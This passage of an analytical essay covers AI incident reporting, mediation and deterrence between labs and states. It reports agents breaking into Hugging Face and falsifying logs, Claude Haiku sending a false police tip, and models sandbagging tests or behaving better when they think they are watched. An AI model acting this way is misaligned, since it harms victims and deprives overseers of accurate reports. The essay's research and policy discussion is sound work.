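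These deadlines are workable for a regulator trying to learn from accidents, but they are too long for a hotline. California's ordinary limit of 15 days is longer than the Cuban missile crisis, which lasted 13. A regulator that demands a report within hours will get one full of guesses, so it makes sense to ask first for what the lab already knows, such as which systems its model has entered, and wait for the explanation. The European code already requires reports in stages, though the first is due too late for a diplomatic crisis.

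### Two incidents from July 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam. Anthropic disclosed the case in October, in a report on unintended actions during its evaluations and internal use. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

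None of the three rules would clearly have required a faster report. Nobody was hurt, and the tip did no serious damage. California's law also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and this model probably falls below that threshold because Haiku is Anthropic's line of small models. Even if the law had applied, the 15 days would have begun only when Anthropic discovered the tip. A shorter deadline wouldn't help if a lab hasn't noticed what its model did, but better monitoring would, as would keeping test models off the live internet, which Anthropic has now done for its internal evaluations.

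The other incident was far more serious. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They then falsified logs to hide what they had done, according to Reuters reporting that VOA cites.

Under the European code, a cyberattack by a model can count as a serious breach, which must be reported within five days. Whether OpenAI had to report would depend on which models it was using and whether it had put them on the European market. California's law covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to bring out that behavior. OpenAI could argue that the agents were in a test, and a regulator could reply that nobody designs a test to break into another company. These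 three rules send the report to a regulator and don't require the lab to call the victim, who needs the information soonest.

If the agents had broken into a Chinese platform instead, its engineers would have seen hundreds of American agents covering their tracks, which looks very much like an intelligence operation. OpenAI might have understood within hours that the break-in was an accident. But unless the company voluntarily called Washington, Bessent could have learned about it from He.

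He would then have had to disown something he knew nothing about. Bessent could repeat what he said after the Hugging Face break-in. UDN's *美財長：美中高層2個月後將於深圳再會 討論AI風險* reports that he held OpenAI's management responsible, not a group of agents. Beijing would be more likely to believe him if the US government also made OpenAI hand over its records and pay for the damage, since a government that had ordered the attack would be reluctant to do either.

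Labs could also warn one another directly. On November 9, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and that the agreement sets no deadlines. A signatory could therefore wait two months to send an alert without clearly breaking its promise. Labs also have little incentive to send alerts, because the lab that sends one suffers the embarrassment while its competitors learn from the incident.

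Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons. A pilot who reports within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator for an unintentional violation, though accidents and crimes are excluded. A similar system for AI would suit near misses like the Philadelphia tip. Labs would be harder to keep anonymous than pilots, because there are few of them and a description of the model might identify the lab.

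### What a mediator can do that direct talks cannot

NASA's system works because pilots tell a third party things they would hide from the regulator. A mediator can likewise use what each side would hide from the other to settle a dispute. In *Mediation and Peace* (2015), the economists Johannes Hörner, Massimo Morelli and Francesco Squintani modelled a mediator who talks to each side privately and then reveals only a recommendation, which either side may reject.

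In a small version of their model, two sides dispute something worth 1, and a fight would destroy 0.2 of it. Each side is strong with probability 0.4 and weak otherwise, and only that side knows which it is. Two equally matched sides each expect 0.4 from a fight. When a strong side fights a weak one, the strong side expects 0.6 and the weak side 0.2.

In direct talks, both sides announce their strength. When they settle, equals split the stake evenly, and a strong side facing a weak one gets 0.6 of it, the least it will accept. But a weak side gains by claiming to be strong. To deter this, two sides that both claim to be strong must fight five times out of six, so that a liar risks fighting a strong opponent. Both sides are strong 16 percent of the time, so the overall risk of a fight is about 13 percent.

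A mediator can lower that risk by being less informative:

1. Each side privately tells the mediator whether it is strong.
2. If both are weak, the mediator recommends an even split.
3. If one is strong and the other weak, the mediator usually recommends 0.6 for the strong side, but recommends an even split a quarter of the time.
4. If both are strong, the mediator recommends an even split three times out of eight and otherwise gives up, and they fight.

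A strong side that hears "split it evenly" can't tell whether its opponent is weak or strong. With these numbers the two are equally likely, so it expects 0.5 from fighting and has no reason to refuse 0.5. If a weak opponent had admitted its weakness directly, the strong side would have insisted on 0.6. A weak side now loses less by admitting weakness and gains less by bluffing, so two strong sides need to fight less often to keep everyone honest, and the risk of a fight falls to 10 percent.

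The mediator helps here only by keeping part of what it knows to itself. In the full model, mediation works better than direct talks when conflict is intense or the sides know little about each other. Hörner and his coauthors also found, to their surprise, that a mediator who can only recommend terms prevents as many fights as an arbitrator who can impose them.

However, both sides in the model must trust the mediator with information that would ruin them if it leaked. The mediator must also be willing to walk away without a deal, though few real mediators want to be known for that. Two strong sides would each prefer an even split to a fight, but if the mediator always tried again, bluffing would become safe again, much as a deadline loses its force when people expect an extension.

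### Why a biased mediator may be believed

A mediator may need to share what it knows, for instance by telling one side that the other won't give way. *Which Side Are You On?* (2003), by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, argues that listeners are most likely to believe a mediator who is on their side.

In the earlier example, the demander A could get 0.75 from a weak B but only 0.55 from a strong one. Now a mediator who knows B's type tells A that B is strong. A mediator who cares only about avoiding conflict would say this even if B were weak, because a demand of 0.55 is safe against either type, so A should ignore it. A mediator who wants A to do well would tell A to demand 0.75 if B were weak, so A can believe this mediator when it says B is strong.

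The end of the Kosovo war in June 1999 fits the theory. NATO had been bombing Yugoslavia for more than two months when two envoys brought its terms to Slobodan Milošević, the Yugoslav president. They were Martti Ahtisaari, the president of neutral Finland, and Viktor Chernomyrdin of Russia, which had opposed the bombing. Milošević had little reason to trust anyone who only wanted the war to end, but he accepted when a friendly government told him that he would get no better terms. The bombing was also destroying his country's bridges and power stations, and he could see from the Russian visit that Russia would not rescue him, so it is hard to say how much the advice mattered.

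### Who could mediate over AI

If Kydd is right, different bodies could persuade different parties. The Frontier Model Forum belongs to the labs, so a regulator would discount its assurance that a model is safe. But the Forum would have little reason to tell a member to withdraw a product unless the danger were real, so the member should take that advice seriously. The reverse applies to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body. When its researchers found Fable 5's safeguards strong, they weakened the case for their own department's order.

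Nonprofit evaluators such as METR and FAR.AI look more neutral, and they already see some of what happens inside the labs. But a lab will discount an evaluator's warnings if it thinks the evaluator wants slower AI development whatever the evidence shows, just as a party to a dispute discounts a mediator who only wants peace. An evaluator could earn more trust by publicly clearing models when its tests find no problems. Evaluators also depend on labs for access, so regulators may suspect them of being too lenient.

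If two rival labs each suspect the other of ignoring a danger, an evaluator could do roughly what Hörner and his coauthors describe. It would see both labs' private test results and recommend that both delay or that neither does, without telling either how advanced the other is. The labs would have to agree in advance on the evaluator and what it could reveal, and lawyers would need to make sure the arrangement didn't look like competitors colluding to restrict supply.

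Disputes between a lab and a government need a mediator whom the government doesn't control. The EU's AI Office can hold a structured dialogue with a lab, but it can't mediate its own disputes, because the lab would be admitting any weakness to the body that sets the fines. American federal courts run confidential mediation programs, in which a mediator can hear each side separately. Such a mediator could have asked Anthropic and the Pentagon in private which few words each could accept. Mediation would have helped less with the underlying question of who decides, because neither side was hiding much about that.

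The United States and China have fewer mediators to choose from. China wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak, while Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", as VOA reports. A pair of envoys like those of 1999 might work better than one institution, because each government would hear bad news from someone it already trusts. The American and Chinese scientists who drafted red lines together in Beijing could do part of that job after an accident, since they know one another and can interpret the logs. They would need both governments' permission to see the logs, and nobody has announced such an arrangement.

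## Where hidden capabilities and shifting power defeat signals

Hotlines and mediators help only when somebody knows the facts and is willing to share them. A party may gain more by hiding its capabilities than by revealing them, and a lab may not know what its own model can do. Even two states that know everything about each other can fight if one will soon be much stronger.

### Capabilities that lose their value when shown

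A government that has found a flaw in a rival's software can break in until the rival repairs it. The simplest way to prove this is to reveal the flaw, but then the rival will repair it. In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), Brendan Green and Austin Long argue that a state with a secret military capability has to weigh the influence gained by revealing it against the advantage lost once its rival adapts. A state loses little by revealing nuclear weapons, since a rival that watches a nuclear test can't do much to make the bomb less destructive.

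The bargaining model shows how concealment can lead to a fight. As before, conflict reduces A's payoff by 0.1 and B's by 0.25. B thinks the odds are even, so it will concede up to 0.75. But A has a secret hacking tool that raises its real chance of winning to 0.9, so A expects 0.8 from conflict and won't settle for 0.75. If A reveals the tool and B disables it, A's chance of winning falls to 0.5 and A can get no more than 0.75, so A says nothing and fights. If part of the advantage would survive disclosure, A might reveal the tool and settle. With a 0.7 chance of winning after disclosure, for instance, A could demand up to 0.95.

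A lab can sometimes show its skill without giving up an attack it could use, as Anthropic did when it published its attack on HAWK, a scheme that had not been deployed. A government with a stock of undisclosed software flaws could similarly publish one and keep the rest, though its rival would then start looking for more.

### Feigned weakness

A strong party wants to look strong while it bargains, but if a fight is coming it would rather look weak, because an opponent that underestimates it will prepare badly. Branislav Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness* (2010) showed that the second motive can outweigh the first, so that a strong party deliberately acts weak.

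His historical example is China's entry into the Korean War. In early October 1950 China warned, through India's ambassador, that it would intervene if American troops crossed into North Korea. The Americans crossed anyway. China then secretly moved a large army into Korea, fought briefly and pulled back, and American forces kept advancing until the Chinese attacked in strength in late November. Once China had decided to fight, it gained more from surprise than it could have from another warning.

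A state that fears an attack on its AI projects has a similar motive. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that China might spread false information to make its AI look less advanced, which would be rational even though it would make a crisis more dangerous. The United States could do the same, although its labs also have to impress customers and investors.

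Looking weak does little to reassure a state's rivals if strong states can look weak too. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its rival has an advanced secret project, and that the rival could hide such a project 80 percent of the time. If the government looks and finds nothing, its estimate falls only to about 26 percent.

### Inspection that gives too much away

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that an arms agreement needs enough monitoring to catch cheating, but not so much that what it reveals endangers the monitored state, and that often no level of monitoring meets both conditions. One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Saddam Hussein had reason to fear that UN inspectors looking for banned weapons would also help his enemies, and American officials later acknowledged using the inspections to spy on Iraq.

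The problem is worse for AI. In a paper in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that civilian and military AI often work exactly the same way, so inspectors would have to look deep into a country's military and economic secrets to tell them apart. Anyone who learns which data center trains a rival's best models also learns which one to attack, and anyone who reads the training code can copy it.

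Vaynman and Volpe therefore propose making military AI easier to recognize, for instance through watermarks or separate hardware. An "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would enforce these standards, and companies would join to gain access to government markets. This could help with weapons, but it would help less with a powerful general model that a lab had built for civilian customers, which a rival might fear just as much.

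Another approach is to limit what inspectors learn. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, call it a central research challenge to check compliance while revealing as little else as possible. A device that reported only whether a data center had stayed below an agreed computation limit would reveal far less than a person reading code, but both sides would have to trust the device.

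### When a lab does not know its own model

Signaling theory usually assumes that senders know their own strength, as job applicants in Spence's model know how hard they find studying. But an AI lab has to discover what its model can do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes current assessments of AI capabilities as imprecise and often wrong.

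Developers can draw new abilities out of a model after the first tests, as the gap between GPT-4o and o1 suggests. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that if a dangerous ability required only a little extra training of an existing model, other countries might get hardly any warning, and the lab that owned the model might not get much more.

Rendall and his coauthors report that frontier models can frequently tell when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently as a result, citing OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra among other evidence. In 2025 Bronson Schoen and colleagues, from the safety lab Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained OpenAI's o3 not to secretly break rules or withhold information. In their tests, the rate of this behavior fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But they also found that the models behaved better when they thought they were being tested,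 so the fall probably overstates how much o3's behavior improved outside tests.

Those experiments measured conduct, but a model can also hide ability. In 2024 Alexander Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research gave models an arithmetic test along with documents indicating that a high score would lead developers to remove some of the models' abilities. Several models deliberately did worse. Because the researchers set up this conflict, the result shows that models can underperform deliberately but doesn't measure how often they do.

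An honest lab can therefore give a false assurance. In the earlier detector example, only about 1 percent of the models that passed were dangerous. If half of the dangerous models recognize the test and hold back, the test catches 45 percent of the dangerous models instead of 90, and more than 6 percent of the models that pass are dangerous.

A costly signal would not reveal the mistake, because it shows only that the lab believes what it is saying, not that its tests work. Suppose the lab agrees to a penalty of 100 if a model it has declared safe turns out to be dangerous. It believes the risk is 1 percent, so it expects to lose about 1 and readily accepts, although its true expected loss is more than 6.

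Poor tests also make liars harder to identify. Suppose one lab in five declares its models safe whatever the tests find, and the others report honestly. If a model that a lab declared safe proves dangerous, there is a 71 percent chance that the lab is dishonest under the original test. With the test that half of the dangerous models can recognize, the chance is 31 percent, so a regulator that punishes the lab severely will probably be punishing an honest mistake.

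But if regulators punish lies and excuse mistakes, a lab has a reason not to look too hard. It makes more sense to base penalties on what the lab does know, such as which tests it ran, how hard it tried to bring out dangerous abilities and how quickly it reported a problem. A lab can sincerely promise to monitor a model after release and withdraw it if necessary, even when it can't sincerely promise that the model is safe. Because of the same uncertainty, a lab may cross one of its own capability thresholds without noticing.

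### When power is about to shift

Suppose two states have no secrets from each other, and both know that one of them will soon be far stronger. They are disputing something worth 1 now and 3 in the future. If they fight now, each has an even chance of taking all of it, and each loses 0.2 by fighting. If they wait, the declining side's chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.1.

1. By fighting now, the declining side can expect half of 4, minus 0.2, which is 1.8.
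2. If it keeps the peace, it can get at most the whole of the present, worth 1.
3. In the future it would expect only 0.1 from fighting (a tenth of 3, minus 0.2), so its rival need not offer it more than 0.1.
4. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.1, and the declining side fights now.

Even if the declining side could get the best possible deal later, it would get 0.5 of the future instead of 0.1. Peace would then be worth 1.5, still less than 1.8.

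If the declining side took all of the present and 1 of the 3 available in the future, each side would end up with 2, compared with 1.8 from fighting. But both sides know that the rising side could later cut the declining side's future share from 1 to 0.1, which is Powell's commitment problem.

The declining side would keep the peace if its chance of winning fell only to a third, or if fighting reduced its payoff by more than 1. It would also keep the peace if it thought the shift was less than about 42 percent likely, because peace without a shift would be worth up to 2.3.

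Advanced AI could produce such a shift. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could do beforehand that would still bind it once it had a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest's measures for showing restraint are meant to solve this problem.

### Deterring AI projects by sabotage

A declining state might be able to stop the shift without a war. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter each other's most dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them, an arrangement they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

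Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a state with sole control of superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly everything, could dominate its rivals. Those rivals would also suffer if the state lost control of the AI. They would not trust a promise of restraint, so they would threaten to disrupt the project, at first covertly and later with open cyberattacks or even strikes on data centers. A state that expected this would not bid for dominance. This form of deterrence, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), relies on a threat to act before a project succeeds, unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on a threat to retaliate after an attack.

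In the example above, suppose sabotage subtracts 0.2 from the declining side's payoff whether or not it works, and prevents the shift 80 percent of the time. The expected payoff from sabotage is then 1.86, slightly more than the 1.8 from war and much more than the 1.1 from doing nothing. If sabotage worked less than 75 percent of the time, war would be the better choice.

It is hard to know when to act. AI Frontiers argues that intelligence agencies can count chips and data centers but may miss the better algorithms that make them more productive. In January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, which it had built with far less infrastructure than comparable American models needed. A breakthrough could also come too quickly for anyone to respond, and monitoring is harder because at least a dozen American labs are working on frontier models.

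Suppose 5 percent of a rival's large AI projects are about to give it a decisive lead, and intelligence agencies raise the alarm over 80 percent of those and 10 percent of the harmless ones. A project that raises an alarm then has only a 30 percent chance of being dangerous. The declining state still attacks, because sabotage is worth about 2.03 to it and waiting 1.94, and seven out of ten of its targets are harmless. If the prospect of retaliation raised the cost of sabotage to 0.5, the state would wait, and three in ten of the alarms it ignored would be real.

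Other critics doubt that a state could say clearly what would trigger an attack. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where an attack is an unmistakable red line. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* finds MAIM's red lines unclear and hard to monitor, and questions whether sabotage could stop progress. Delaney notes that a rival could also expand its computing capacity in steps too small for any one of them to seem to justify an attack.

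*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* explains that the arrangement also requires labs to be secure enough to keep out criminals and terrorists, but not so secure that rival governments can no longer see their progress or sabotage it. When Anthropic delays a training run to protect its models from theft, as it did in November, it may also make this kind of deterrence harder.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but it doesn't show that threats of sabotage would work. They answer the timing problem more directly by proposing to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. They say most projections allow months or years between that point and superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also point out that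 the biggest data centers are too large and hot to hide easily underground.

Hendrycks and Khoja don't think red lines have to be precise. The United States has never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack on its infrastructure would have to be to bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid. The analogy has limits, because a grid failure would be obvious, whereas a lab might hand over its research to AI gradually. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that states clarify their limits through regular talks and, if those fail, through small acts of sabotage that serve as warnings.

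Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organization RAND raised a different objection, that a state loses its project whether it halts or is sabotaged, so the threat of sabotage doesn't give it much reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would still be useful if a rival kept racing. The rival would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This is a reasonable defense of sabotage as a way to gain time, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that sabotage would deter a rival.

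Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect any pause to be temporary, since better algorithms and hardware would eventually let states do without huge data centers. If labs became secure against hacking and covert sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles. They consider deterrence worth studying but can't say whether it would make nuclear war more or less likely than a race would. Delaney estimates about a 25 percent chance that sabotage, or the threat of it, will slow AI development by at least six months.

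Some researchers want to reduce the temptation to launch preventive attacks rather than threaten such attacks. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* suggests mutual restraint and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favors resilience, modeled on the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. In the power-shift example, a state confident that it could ride out a rival's breakthrough would expect its chances to fall less, perhaps only to a third, and would have no reason to strike first.

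### The suicide region

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a bleaker conclusion about racing. In its model, the first of two developers to deploy a powerful AI wins a prize if the AI is safe, but both suffer the same disaster if it is unsafe.

Suppose an AI has a 0.5 probability of being safe. The first developer to deploy it spends 2 on building it and wins a prize worth 10 if it is safe. If it is unsafe, both developers lose 20. Deploying first is worth −7 on average (5 from the prize, minus 10 for disaster and 2 for the investment). The other developer faces the same risk but can't win the prize, so its average payoff is −10. Each developer would therefore rather deploy first than let the other do so, although both would get 0 if neither deployed.

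With these numbers, deploying first is better than coming second whenever the prize exceeds 4, but deployment is worthwhile in itself only if the prize exceeds 24. The paper calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If the harm from the disaster were 200 instead of 20, the upper value would rise to 204 and the lower one would stay at 4. A worse disaster therefore widens the region without deterring anyone, because it harms the leader and the follower equally and cancels out of the comparison.

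The size of the disaster cancels out only because the model assumes that the rival will deploy anyway, so waiting gives up the prize without reducing the risk. If one developer's waiting can lead the other to hold back too, a worse disaster does deter. With a disaster of 20, waiting is better than deploying once the chance that the other will hold back exceeds 30 percent. With a disaster of 200, a chance of just over 3 percent is enough.

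The paper defends its assumption on the grounds that it describes a race already under way. It contrasts its approach with a 2025 RAND model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, in which developers choose whether to race, and both can hold back if the potential harm exceeds the advantage of being first. The models therefore differ mainly in whether a developer can still influence its rival. A government that believes it can't influence its rival will race, and by racing it may make that belief true.

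In the numerical example, the paper's profit-sharing remedy would give the loser about 45 percent of the prize, and its liability remedy would add a penalty of 40 for deploying an unsafe system. But according to the paper, nobody could put up enough money in advance to cover a global catastrophe. Verification has mixed effects in the paper's analysis, because a developer that can see its rival is far behind can be careful, but one that sees its rival about to succeed may rush out an unsafe system of its own.

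Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the race is avoidable. They start from a payoff table in which racing is the best choice whatever the other side does, then adjust it for the dangers of racing, doubts about the prize and the benefits of cooperation. In their final version, each side gets 5 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each side then does best by copying the other. With those values, holding back is the better choice if the other side has more than a one-in-three chance of doing the same, although the authors intend only the order of the values to matter.

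### Whether uncertainty calms rivals

All of these arguments for racing or attacking assume that a lead in AI could become overwhelming. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a slight lead would be enough. A rival could catch up by distilling the leader's models or stealing them, and they report that AI companies are nowhere near secure enough to stop the best-resourced governments. Military strength may also depend on large numbers of weapons, which take time to build even with excellent AI.

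Fearon, in the same collection as Vaynman and Volpe, argues that AI won't free a nuclear-armed state from the fear of nuclear retaliation. To be safe, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of its opponent's weapons at once, with a plan it could never test in real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its command systems disconnected from outside networks. If he is right, war between nuclear powers will remain far too destructive to be worthwhile for the declining side in the power-shift example.

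Leaders' beliefs may matter more than whether Fearon is right. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it, which makes a preventive war less likely. A nuclear power also seems unlikely to attack another over an activity that looks harmless. But Rendall and colleagues think this could change if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very fast. Sarah Kreps, by contrast, thinks the main danger is the long period of ambiguity before human-level AI arrives, because states may misjudge each other. She suggests that a faster, more transparent race could be more stable. Miles Brundage objects that speed itself is the danger because it leads developers to neglect safety.

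The power-shift example suggests that the effect of uncertainty depends on what the rivals are unsure about. A state that is unsure whether a decisive shift is coming has good reason to wait if it puts the chance below 42 percent. Uncertainty about who is already ahead is more dangerous, because each side may overestimate its chances of winning. A state can have both kinds of doubt, and a surprise like DeepSeek's could make it both more afraid of a shift and less sure of its own position. Doubt about superintelligence also has a downside even when it keeps the peace, because leaders who dismiss the technology as science fiction will be slow to guard against losing control of it.
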